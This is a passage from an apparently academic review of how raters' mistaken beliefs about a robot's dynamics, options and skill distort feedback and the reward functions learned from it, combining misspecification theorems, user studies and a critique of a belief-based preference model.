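In the umbrella example, a rater who misjudges the spill chance by 0.01 changes the learned cost by only 0.1. Engineers could tolerate slightly misinformed raters if small errors had such small effects in general, but the main theoretical results on this question are discouraging. These results come from inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner watches a person act instead of reading their ratings.

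Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy exactly. The learner assumes a behaviour model, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and looks for a reward function that would produce the observed policy under that rule. The paper covers the three standard models, in which the person always acts optimally, follows the softmax rule, or maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability (maximal causal entropy).

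If the learner assumes the wrong dynamics, none of these models guarantees a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the dynamics would still lead to similar policies, but left the question open. Their next paper showed that this is not guaranteed.

To do this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but none of the robot's choices. They used a measure called the STARC distance:

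$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2$$

The function $s$ puts each reward function into a standard form. It removes differences that cannot affect how policies rank, such as giving the same reward slightly earlier or later with the right adjustment for discounting, and then scales the result to length 1. The distance ranges from 0, when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. A small distance also limits how much return a robot can lose by pursuing one reward function when the other is correct.

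The theorem applies to any behaviour model that depends only on the expected reward of each action, not on how that reward is divided among the possible next states. This includes all three standard models. Suppose the person acts according to dynamics $T_2$ while the learner assumes $T_1$. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ at all, then for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the learner is not guaranteed to find a reward function within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

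Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. That seems slightly overstated, because by their formula a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a very large error.

Tiny errors in a person's beliefs matter because large rewards can magnify them. Suppose an action takes the robot to place A or place B, and the person thinks the chances are 50:50 when they are 51:49. One reward function gives 0 in both places. Another gives +1,000 at A and −1,000 at B. The person thinks the action is worth 0 under both reward functions, so they behave the same way, and no amount of observation can tell the two apart. With the true chances, the second reward function makes the action worth $0.51 \times 1000 - 0.49 \times 1000 = 20$. Rewards of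 ±1,000,000 would make it worth 20,000, and swapping the signs of the rewards would make the value negative.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with a slippery floor. A robot moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. The person thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take the robot straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, but the robot never slips. One possible reward function gives 1 point for every move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for every move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, and 1 for a straight step left and −2 for a diagonal one. Both would make going right worth 1 point on average if the floor were slippery, but on the real floor the first rewards the robot for going right and the second for going left.

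These are worst-case results. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, so the results don't show that a typical small error does serious damage. Few people have preferences in which a million points depend on where the robot's wheel lands, and a learner that favours simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer such preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of possible reward functions may remove the bad pairs. The umbrella example limits the set by leaving only one number unknown, and the error in that number stays in proportion to the error in the belief. The error isn't limited in this way when the reward function is a neural network that can assign almost any reward to any situation.

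Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experimental work by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of people can cause large errors in the learned reward but that better models reduce them. So it is probably still worth making the assumed beliefs more accurate, even though this cannot guarantee a good result until they are exactly right.

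The theorem doesn't cover ratings directly, but a lemma that Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 helps extend it to some of them. If a behaviour model is not robust to a wrong assumption, neither is anything calculated from the policy it produces. Ratings under Gong and Zhang's rule are calculated from the rater's expected policy, so they are not robust to that assumption either if the possible reward functions are unrestricted. The lemma doesn't apply to partial-return ratings because they don't depend on an expected policy.

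A wrong assumption about noise is much less serious. If people follow the softmax rule and the learner models their beliefs correctly, the learned reward function still ranks every policy correctly, however far off the learner's value of $\beta$, which represents how careless people are.

### When the rater doesn't know the robot's options

A rater can also be wrong about what the robot could have done. Suppose the rater in the coffee example doesn't know that the robot has an umbrella. Going without one is then the only option they can imagine, so its probability is 1 and they give the wet run 5 out of 5. The learner's model includes the umbrella and treats the rater as aware of it. The learner therefore infers that the rater prefers the robot to get wet, and the closer the rating is to 5, the stronger the preference it infers.

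Researchers call it *choice-set misspecification* when the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

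Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava, and measured how much return the robot lost when it was wrong about which routes the person could choose from. The median loss was 0 for all five kinds of error they tested, so the robot often ended up with an equally good policy. The average loss was highest, at 2.06 points, when the person didn't have the best route available and the robot also left out some of the routes the person did have. It was 0.23 points or less for the other four kinds. A few large losses, including one of 24.7 points, account for much of the 2.06 average.

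In one such case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

Researchers disagree about whether a learner should assume that a person has too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest too many, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend too few. In their example, a person steers a robot arm clumsily and cannot help spilling some coffee. A robot that thinks the person could have kept the cup level may become certain that they wanted a spill, while one that assumes too few options will, at worst, learn nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes that the person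 always picks the best option available and that the learner knows this, whereas the learner in Freedman and colleagues' simulations allows for noise. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

For misinformed raters, the advice to assume too few options looks safer. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, assuming extra options helped slightly on average when the person already had the best option, and hurt when they didn't. A rater who has never heard of the umbrella is missing the best option. However, both papers studied people who show the robot what to do, and the advice has yet to be tested with people who only rate the robot's behaviour.

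## Experiments on whether beliefs change people's feedback

The umbrella example assumes that people who are wrong about a robot rate it differently from people who are right. To test this, an experimenter has to change people's beliefs about the robot without changing what they want, and see whether their feedback changes. Shaheen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, a randomized trial with 211 people, which they presented at the IJCAI-ECAI conference in August 2026.

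### The cliff-walking trial

Participants helped a character called Elfie the Elf plan a route to a cookie. Each map was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles, with 12 to 25 holes that Elfie could fall into. The start and the cookie were in opposite corners of the same row, so she could go fairly straight, past the holes, or take a longer way around.

The better route depends on whether the ground is slippery. The researchers set the reward at −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole, and calculated the best policy for every map twice, once for stable ground and once for slippery ground. On stable ground, Elfie always moves as planned. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of sliding in whenever she is on a tile next to a hole. Each step along an edge loses about 33 points on average, so a detour of several steps is worth taking. The same detour would only add step penalties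 on stable ground.

The goal for all participants throughout was to reach the cookie and avoid the cliffs. Only the information about the ground varied. The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps that showed either dry grass or ice and snow. After some baseline questions, each person received one of two messages, again at random. One told them to relax because "cliff edges are completely safe". The other warned that the tiles were "extremely slippery" and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message told people which route to choose, because the researchers wanted to change their beliefs and not just have them follow orders.

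Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. Next, they played three games in random order, each with five scored rounds. In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and one suited to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a route the program had already planned. In the "off" game, they could place up to five obstacles, each of which cut the plan short and made the program replan from there. This game only loosely imitates an off-switch, since a real one would stop the robot without making it replan.

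The researchers chose not to have Elfie walk any of the planned routes, because people who saw her slip or cross safely might have changed their minds about the ground partway through the experiment.

To put all three games on one scale, the researchers measured how far each participant's routes were from the best routes for stable ground ($d_{\text{stable}}$) and for slippery ground ($d_{\text{slippery}}$):

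$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

The distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map is 125. Someone who always picks the route for stable ground scores near 0, and someone who always picks the one for slippery ground scores near 125. The researchers then converted these scores to standard deviations.

### How much of the effect goes through the belief

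A difference in feedback between the two groups would show that the message affected feedback, but not that it did so by changing beliefs. *Mediation analysis* is meant to isolate the role of beliefs by splitting the message's effect on feedback into an *indirect effect*, which goes through the belief, and a *direct effect*, which is the rest. The indirect effect is the product $a \times b$, where $a$ is the effect of the message on perceived risk and $b$ is how strongly perceived risk predicts feedback among people who read the same message.

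The researchers ran this analysis separately for grass and ice. Negative numbers mean that the reassuring message led to lower perceived risk, or to less cautious feedback, than the warning did.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message to perceived risk ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk to feedback ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect ($a \times b$) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
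| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

To get the intervals, the researchers drew 20,000 random values of $a$ and $b$ from within their margins of error and multiplied each pair. Neither interval includes zero, so they concluded that the message works partly by changing people's beliefs about the ground.

The direct effects are also large. The total effect is about one standard deviation in both settings, and perceived risk accounts for 56% of it on grass and 33% on ice. The belief may matter more than this suggests, because a single five-point question is a crude measure of what someone thinks about the ground, and anything it misses is counted in the direct effect. But some participants may have treated the message as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted to see.

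### How well the trial supports its claims

The total effect is the best-supported result. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the groups should have differed only by chance before reading them, and a difference of one standard deviation is hard to explain by chance.

The indirect effect is less certain because the researchers measured perceived risk rather than assigning it, so $b$ is a correlation. Nervous people, for example, might both rate the edge as dangerous and prefer long routes. To guard against this, the researchers recorded participants' risk ratings and had them draw their own route before the message appeared.

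Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who read the warning carefully may rate the edge as risky and choose cautious routes, while people who skim it do neither. With the reassuring message, careful readers may give low risk ratings and choose bold routes. Ratings and routes would then be correlated in both groups even if people were only giving answers that matched the text.

Shaheen and colleagues also describe the effect as robust across the three kinds of feedback, but their tests don't show that the effects are equal. They found no significant differences (p ≥ 0.120), but with only about 105 people in each setting, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. To show that the effects are practically the same, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how big a difference would matter and then rule out anything bigger.

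The indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, but the 95% interval runs from 0.102 smaller to 0.641 larger. That range includes both no difference and a difference almost twice as large as the indirect effect on ice.

The participants' average age was 20, and 97.2% were affiliated with Arizona State University. People elsewhere would presumably also avoid slippery cliffs, but the size of the effect might well differ. The researchers also acknowledge that the messages were much blunter than most real misunderstandings about a robot.

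A bigger limitation for learning from ratings is that participants judged planned routes without seeing the robot travel them. They had to imagine how each route would turn out, which required some belief about the ground. Even someone who judges only by results, as the partial-return model assumes, would have had to use that belief. A rater who watches a recording of a robot crossing safely can see the result and may not need the belief. The trial therefore shows that beliefs affect how people judge plans, but it doesn't show whether they affect ratings of finished demonstrations.

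### Judging a car after watching it drive well or badly

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of capability beliefs using recordings of real driving. Participants chose one clip from each of 15 pairs. Beforehand, one group watched a video of good driving, another watched a video of bad driving, and a third watched neither. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group.

The answers of the two groups that had watched a video differed significantly (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there are no ties, this means that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time. That is a noticeable effect for one short video, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

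Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video, so the study can't show whether good driving raised people's expectations, bad driving lowered them, or both. If the no-video group really was halfway between the other two, the study, with 46 people per group, would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting either difference.

The more debatable choice was to keep only answers in which participants were highly confident. Dandekar and colleagues defend this filter in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and there is a reasonable case for it. Someone who can't tell which clip is better may click nearly at random, and enough random clicks would hide a real effect of belief.

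However, participants formed their confidence after watching the video. If watching bad driving makes some people less sure of their answers, the filter removes more people from one group than from the other, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike. A learning algorithm would also normally receive the hesitant answers. They might weaken the effect, or they might strengthen it, since people may rely on their expectations most when two clips look about equally good. Analysing all the answers alongside the filtered ones would be the best way to find out.

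### One step, three different dogs

An older experiment found that people's opinion of a learner can even change whether their feedback is positive or negative. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest.

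Participants scored each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but people with a "bad" dog gave it an average of +9.8, while those with an "alright" dog gave it −18.3 and those with a "good" dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the learner would normally do. Suppose that three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. The middle action is an improvement of 3 if the dog usually picks the worst one, but a loss of 3 if it usually picks the best. The rater can only guess what the dog usually does, so their belief about its ability affects the score.

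The scores for the "alright" dog don't fit this explanation very well. It did exactly what it had done before, so the advantage should have been about zero. But it received the lowest average of the three, though the difference from the "good" dog was not significant. Perhaps people were annoyed that it had not improved.

Participants' beliefs were correct in this experiment, since the "bad" dog had behaved badly. Even so, a program that treats the scores as a direct measure of how desirable the step is will get contradictory answers. If the rater is mistaken about the learner's usual behaviour, a program that corrects for that behaviour will make the wrong correction.

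### Correcting a real robot arm

Correcting a robot in person can take physical effort, unlike watching a dog on a screen. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it to the right place. Each supervised 64 attempts.

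The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied its *legibility*, meaning how early an observer can tell where it is heading. Some participants saw short, efficient movements, some saw exaggerated movements that revealed the target early, and some saw movements that started towards the wrong target.

The researchers expected people to trust the more competent arm and therefore correct it later, but people corrected it earlier. When the arms moved efficiently, people stepped in with 14% of the planned path left for the more competent arm and 5% left for the less competent one. With exaggerated movements, the figures were 16% and 4%. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The pattern did not appear when the movements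 were misleading, perhaps because people couldn't tell early enough whether anything was wrong.

Someone supervising the poor arm had to deal with 48 failures in 64 attempts, and might have waited to save effort rather than because of their expectations. The researchers also treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which they acknowledge may make the results look more certain than they are.

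Wang and colleagues also report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor arm's failures and 2.8% of the competent arm's. These rates don't match the paper's correction counts. Thirty people supervised the poor arm, with 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes in total. At the reported error rates, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. For the competent arm, the rates imply 608 corrections, but the paper reports 539.

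Swapping the two rates for missed failures gives expected totals of about 1,409 and 567, which are much closer. The labels may therefore be reversed, which would mean that people overlooked more failures by the competent arm, as the researchers had predicted. The figures on how early people stepped in don't depend on these rates.

Either way, a robot that learns from corrections can be misled. Many methods treat a lack of correction as approval, so they count a failure that somebody lets pass as good behaviour. And if people step in sooner when a competent robot strays, a program that ignores their expectations may infer that they mind the same small deviation more from a competent robot.

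Participants in this experiment also falsely believed that the arm was learning from their corrections, because the researchers had told them so. It was following a script. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that such beliefs can change how people teach. In three of the studies, the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements, glances and responses made it look as though it did. People responded by exaggerating their actions, adjusting their timing and changing what they showed the robot. Those changes could not help a robot that wasn't learning, and a program later trained on the recordings might learn the exaggeration as part of the task.

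### Star ratings and choices for a robot that is learning

The scripted arm could not improve, but a robot that learns may change its rater's expectations during the session. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues asked 30 people to teach a Pepper robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half rated each movement from one to five stars, while the others watched two movements at a time and chose the better one. Teaching ended after five hits in a row or 80 movements.

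With choices, the robot first got the ball into the cup after an average of 19 movements, compared with 36 for star ratings. Each type of feedback needed its own learning algorithm, so the researchers repeated the experiment, replacing the human raters with cameras that measured the distance between ball and cup. The table gives the average share of movements that landed the ball in the cup.

| | Feedback from people | Feedback from cameras |
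|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single movements | 18% | 25% |
| Choices between two movements | 30% | 19% |

The algorithm for choices did worse than the one for ratings when both used cameras, so the algorithm can't be the reason people taught the robot better with choices. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing movements than at rating them. That seems right, although the test was a little unfair to the star ratings, because the cameras gave the algorithm exact distances and five stars convey much less detail.

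Interviews suggest another reason for the difference. At first, many people gave a high rating when the ball came close to the cup. Once the robot had succeeded, they gave high ratings only for hits. The paper says in one place that six of the 15 people in this group changed their standards, and in another that ten did. Nobody who chose between movements reported doing so.

The researchers had deliberately not shown participants what a good movement looked like, so participants learned something new about what the robot could do when they saw its first hit. Their beliefs became more accurate, so a near miss that earned five stars early on might earn three later. An algorithm that pools all the ratings would treat these two ratings as contradictory. Correcting a rater's belief during a session can therefore also harm learning somewhat, unless the algorithm takes into account when the belief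 changed.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found signs of the same drift in video games. It grouped similar-looking moments from recordings of people giving live feedback to a learning program. In two of the three games, similar moments received clearly different scores. *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that people reward effort early on and expect results later, but tiredness or boredom could produce the same pattern.

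Asking raters to choose between two movements removes the problem of changing standards, because a rater who becomes stricter judges both more strictly. Asking for choices doesn't help when a false belief favours one option. The rater who overestimates the risk of a spill will still choose the run without the umbrella, and participants in the cliff-walking trial chose between routes according to what they had read about the ground.

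Other beliefs about the robot can also affect star ratings. Two people gave Pepper extra stars to motivate it. Another rated it strictly, hoping it would change its movements, and was disappointed when it didn't. That person did not know that the program updated only after every tenth rating.

### From changed feedback to a wrong reward

Together, these experiments give good reason to doubt that feedback depends only on what people want. The evidence is strongest for plans on a screen, where randomly varying the information people had about the dynamics changed their feedback by about a standard deviation. For recorded driving, the evidence is one significant difference in a filtered sample. With real robots, people's feedback changed with the robot's past performance, but the researchers did not manipulate beliefs separately and inferred their role from people's behaviour or interviews.

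There is much less evidence about mistaken beliefs that people already hold. The beliefs in the cliff-walking trial were not false, because there was no real ground to compare them with. *Distill* (2026) tested a way of using people's instructions to a robot to work out what they really want. It reports that three participants were unsure about the robot's autonomy or abilities, but the researchers say only that such differences between participants may affect the results.

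The last step, from distorted feedback to a wrong reward function, is also largely untested with people. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a robot on their participants' answers, and Hindemith and colleagues trained a real robot but did not vary what people believed about it. Most evidence for this step comes from mathematics and simulated raters. Gong and Zhang's coffee-delivery study comes closest to testing it with real raters.

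## Beliefs about what the robot will be able to do after training

When a rater chooses between two clips of a robot, the choice affects how the robot will behave after training. Suppose the car from the cliff-road example drives safely in both clips, once along the edge and once on the slower detour, and the rater prefers the faster drive. A program that learns from this choice will make the car more likely to take the edge road in future, however well it can steer by then. The preference is therefore useful for training only if the car will be able to repeat the fast drive without slipping.

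People seem to look ahead when they give feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. Although the instructions called these messages feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet achieved anything with these objects, so the researchers took the rewards as hints about what it should do next.

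Participants also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because their idea of how Sophie learned had changed. Neither finding shows that people imagine how skilled a robot will eventually be. The driving-video study comes closer to showing this, where clips of good and bad driving led to different choices.

### The belief-based preference model

Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret model but drop its assumption that the robot acts perfectly after the clip. In their *belief-based preference model*, the rater imagines a policy that the robot will have after training, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, and favours clips whose actions have a high advantage under it:

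$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)\right)}$$

The sums run over the steps of clip 1 and clip 2, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A rater who imagines a perfect robot answers as the regret model predicts, while one who imagines a clumsy robot gives less credit to actions that need a skilful follow-up.

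A small decision problem in the paper isolates this effect. The robot first chooses between a safe action, which leads to an outcome worth 0, and a risky action, which leads to a state where it has to act again. The right move in that state gains 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. In an earlier version used by Knox and colleagues, the outcome of the risky action depended on luck. Dandekar and colleagues made the outcome depend on the robot's next move.

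The rater sees only the first step of each option. If the robot will make the wrong move with probability $p$, the risky action is worth

$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

when discounting is left out. It is better than the safe action if $p$ is below 0.5. Both actions start from the same state, so the difference between their advantages is simply the difference between their values. With $\beta = 1$, raters with different expectations answer as follows (the error rates are invented):

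| What the rater goes by | Value of the risky action | Chance of choosing the risky clip |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return (the clip alone) | 0 | 50% |
| Regret (no errors afterwards) | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Belief that the robot errs 10% of the time | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Belief that it errs 45% of the time | 1 | 73% |
| Belief that it errs 60% of the time | −2 | 12% |

If the trained robot will err 60% of the time but the rater expects 10%, the rater will almost always choose the risky clip. A robot trained on these choices will average −2 points per attempt, when playing safe would have averaged 0. If the rater instead expects 60% and the robot will err only 20% of the time, the robot learns to play safe and forgoes an average of 6 points per attempt.

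### The ideal belief

Given a fixed set of pairs for the rater to compare, each possible set of answers would produce some policy after training. Dandekar and colleagues call the best of these policies $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$, and they define an *ideal belief* as one that would lead the rater to give the answers that produce it. This policy may be far from perfect, because the pairs limit what training can achieve. Working out an ideal belief might require full knowledge of the dynamics and the learning algorithm, so real raters shouldn't be expected to hold one, but they can be measured against it.

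The *agent–labeler disagreement* at a state and action ("labeler" is the paper's word for the rater) is the distance between the rater's value and the ideal one:

$$\delta = \left| Q^{\pi^*_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a) \right|$$

Several beliefs are usually ideal, and the smallest distance to any of them is the one used. When raters answer without noise, only the order of the values affects their answers. If the risky action is really worth −2, a rater who values it at −9 exaggerates the danger but still gives the right answer.

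### What a wrong belief can cost

The paper's main theorem limits the damage from one wrong value. If $J$ is a policy's expected return, and $\pi^\delta_{\text{post}}$ is the policy that results when the rater is off by $\delta$ about one action in one state, then

$$J(\pi^\delta_{\text{post}}) \;\geq\; J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the rater compares single steps and makes no random errors, and that the robot stores a separate choice for every state, so training on one state never changes what it does in another. It also assumes that training produces a deterministic policy consistent with every comparison.

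The proof has five steps:

1. Because the robot respects every comparison, it takes the action that the rater values most in each state.
2. A single wrong value changes nothing until it puts the wrong action, $a'$, at the top in its state, $s'$. The robot then takes $a'$ there and behaves as before everywhere else.
3. A standard identity expresses the difference between two policies' returns through the advantages of the actions on which they differ. Here only $s'$ contributes, so the change in return is

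$$\frac{d(s')}{1-\gamma}\left[Q(s', a') - Q(s', a^*)\right]$$

where $a^*$ is the action the robot should have taken and $d(s')$ is the share of its time, suitably discounted, that it spends in $s'$.

4. The wrong action can be worse than the right one by at most $\delta$, since an error of $\delta$ was enough to lift it to the top.
5. The share $d(s')$ is at most 1, which gives the bound.

Step 4 has a gap because it uses the true values of the ideal trained policy, while the definition measures $\delta$ from the nearest ideal belief, which need not match those values. Suppose the trained robot always makes the wrong move, so the risky action is worth −10, but the rater believes it is worth 0.05. A rater who believed it was worth −0.05 would have answered correctly, so the disagreement is at most 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem then bounds the loss by 1, but the robot loses about 10.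 Measuring $\delta$ from the true values closes the gap.

With that repair the bound holds, but it is very loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It multiplies the rater's error by 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, by 100 if it is 0.99 and by 1,000 if it is 0.999. In the same example, $\delta$ is now 10.05, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the theorem allows a loss of about 1,000, even though the best and worst possible results there are only 20 points apart.

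The bound is loose because step 5 allows for a robot that spends all its time in the one state where the rater is wrong. If the robot faces the choice only once, at the start, $d(s')$ equals $1-\gamma$. This cancels the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $\delta$ however large $\gamma$ is.

If the reward for a single step can vary by at most $r$, no two policies can differ by more than $r/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only when $\delta$, the rater's error about the robot's whole future, is smaller than $r$.

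A corollary extends the theorem to raters with several wrong values by replacing $\delta$ with the largest error. This works if the errors are in different states, because the robot then loses no more in each state than the error there, but it can fail if two errors are in the same state. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 7, but the rater believes they are worth 8 and 9. Because the rater undervalues the first action and overvalues the second, the robot picks the second and loses 3, even though each error is only 2.

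The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is often large enough to hide this, but not always. In one example, a robot faces the same choice at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Action A earns 1 point each time and action B loses 2. The values are $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ for A and $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$ for B. A rater who believes the values are 8 for A and 9 for B teaches the robot to choose B every time, which gives a return of −20 where A would have given 10. The loss is 30, which exceeds the corollary's limit of 20. (To hold those beliefs here, the rater would also have to be wrong about what the actions do, since the robot's later conduct affects both values equally.) Doubling the largest error gives a limit of 40, which is safe in general.

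### An experiment with unsteady robots

Real robots generalise from one state to another, and no amount of training removes all their limits. The theorem covers neither of these properties, so Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation. Their robot moved on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each subtracted 200. Any other step subtracted 1 point.

The robot had a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of moving at random instead of taking the action its policy preferred. This noise stood in for any lasting limit on performance, such as imprecise motors or a neural network that is too small. A simulated rater believed that the noise level was $\varepsilon'$ and imagined the best policy for a robot with that much noise. The researchers used the belief-based model to generate comparisons from 100 random trajectories. They then trained the robot by contrastive preference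 learning, a method that derives a policy from comparisons without first fitting a reward function.

The average returns, with 95% intervals, were:

| Actual noise | Rater believed 0 | Rater believed 0.1 | Rater believed 0.3 | Rater believed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 ± 0.05 | 3.49 ± 0.07 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | 3.47 ± 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 ± 0.15 | 1.47 ± 0.17 | −0.88 ± 0.14 | −0.32 ± 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 ± 0.21 | −4.92 ± 0.22 | −3.70 ± 0.19 | −4.14 ± 0.22 |
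| 0.5 | −8.45 ± 0.26 | −10.91 ± 0.32 | −8.18 ± 0.26 | −7.36 ± 0.25 |

The returns are small because the discount factor was only 0.7, so 200 points that arrive eight steps later count as about 12.

The researchers expected performance to fall as the rater's belief moved away from the truth. The correct belief did give the highest return at three of the four noise levels. At noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5, a rater who expected perfect control taught the robot to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell off.

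The exception is an actual noise level of 0.1, where a rater who wrongly expected no noise produced a return of 3.11, more than twice the 1.47 that the correct belief produced, and the intervals are far apart. At 0.3, the correct belief produced a slightly higher return than expecting no noise. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference of 0.37 is larger than its margin of error, which is about 0.28 if the runs were independent.

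More accurate expectations did not reliably give better results either. When the robot had no noise, a rater who expected a noise level of 0.5 did twice as well as one who expected 0.3. Expecting no noise also gave better results than expecting 0.1 at every actual noise level, including 0.1. The training method, contrastive preference learning, may be part of the reason, though nobody has checked this. It was built for raters who judge by regret, and of the four raters, only the one who expects no noise judges that way.

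Dandekar and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right. The simulated raters followed the belief-based model by design, so the results are about what would happen if people rated this way.

### Expecting too much and expecting too little

In the grid world, underestimating the robot was mostly a worse mistake than overestimating it, the opposite of what the cliff-edge story suggests. In the table's six cases where the rater overestimated the robot by expecting less noise than there was, the result was on average 0.9 points worse than with the correct belief. In the six cases where the rater underestimated it by expecting more noise, the result was 3.3 points worse.

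Much of that gap comes from the robot with no noise, which could lose the most points through needless caution. It lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points when it was underestimated. Across the noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 alone, the average losses are much closer, at 1.9 points for overestimating and 1.5 for underestimating.

Caution also reduced the return unusually sharply in this grid, because with a discount factor of 0.7, a detour of two extra steps roughly halves the value of reaching the goal. Where accidents are rare but severe, overestimating the robot can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the cliff road saves 1 point per trip and a fall loses 100, so the road is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below 1%. A rater who believes the chance is 0.5% when it is really 3% loses 2 points per trip on average, while one who believes it is 3% when it is really 0.5% loses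 half a point. Raters who underestimate the robot can never lose more than the 1 point that the road saves, but those who overestimate it can lose up to 99.

Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates, which the rater discovers as soon as a car goes over the edge. If the car always takes the detour, nobody gets a chance to find out that it could have managed the edge, so the small loss may continue for as long as the car is in use.

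### Which robot to judge for

Dandekar and colleagues suggest that a rater might be thinking of what the robot does now, what similar robots have done before, or the best that such robots could do. Learning algorithms also build in assumptions about what feedback means, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts two of them. TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built after their experiment with virtual dogs, treats feedback as the action's advantage under the robot's current policy.

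Judging the robot as it is is practical because the rater only has to watch, not forecast. Some theory also supports it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if feedback equals the advantage under the current policy, COACH settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also credits feedback to earlier actions. That proof relies on advantages averaging to zero under the policy the robot is actually following, which keeps later feedback from distorting what the robot learns about earlier actions. If the rater has a false picture of the current policy, the average need not be zero, and the proof no longer applies.

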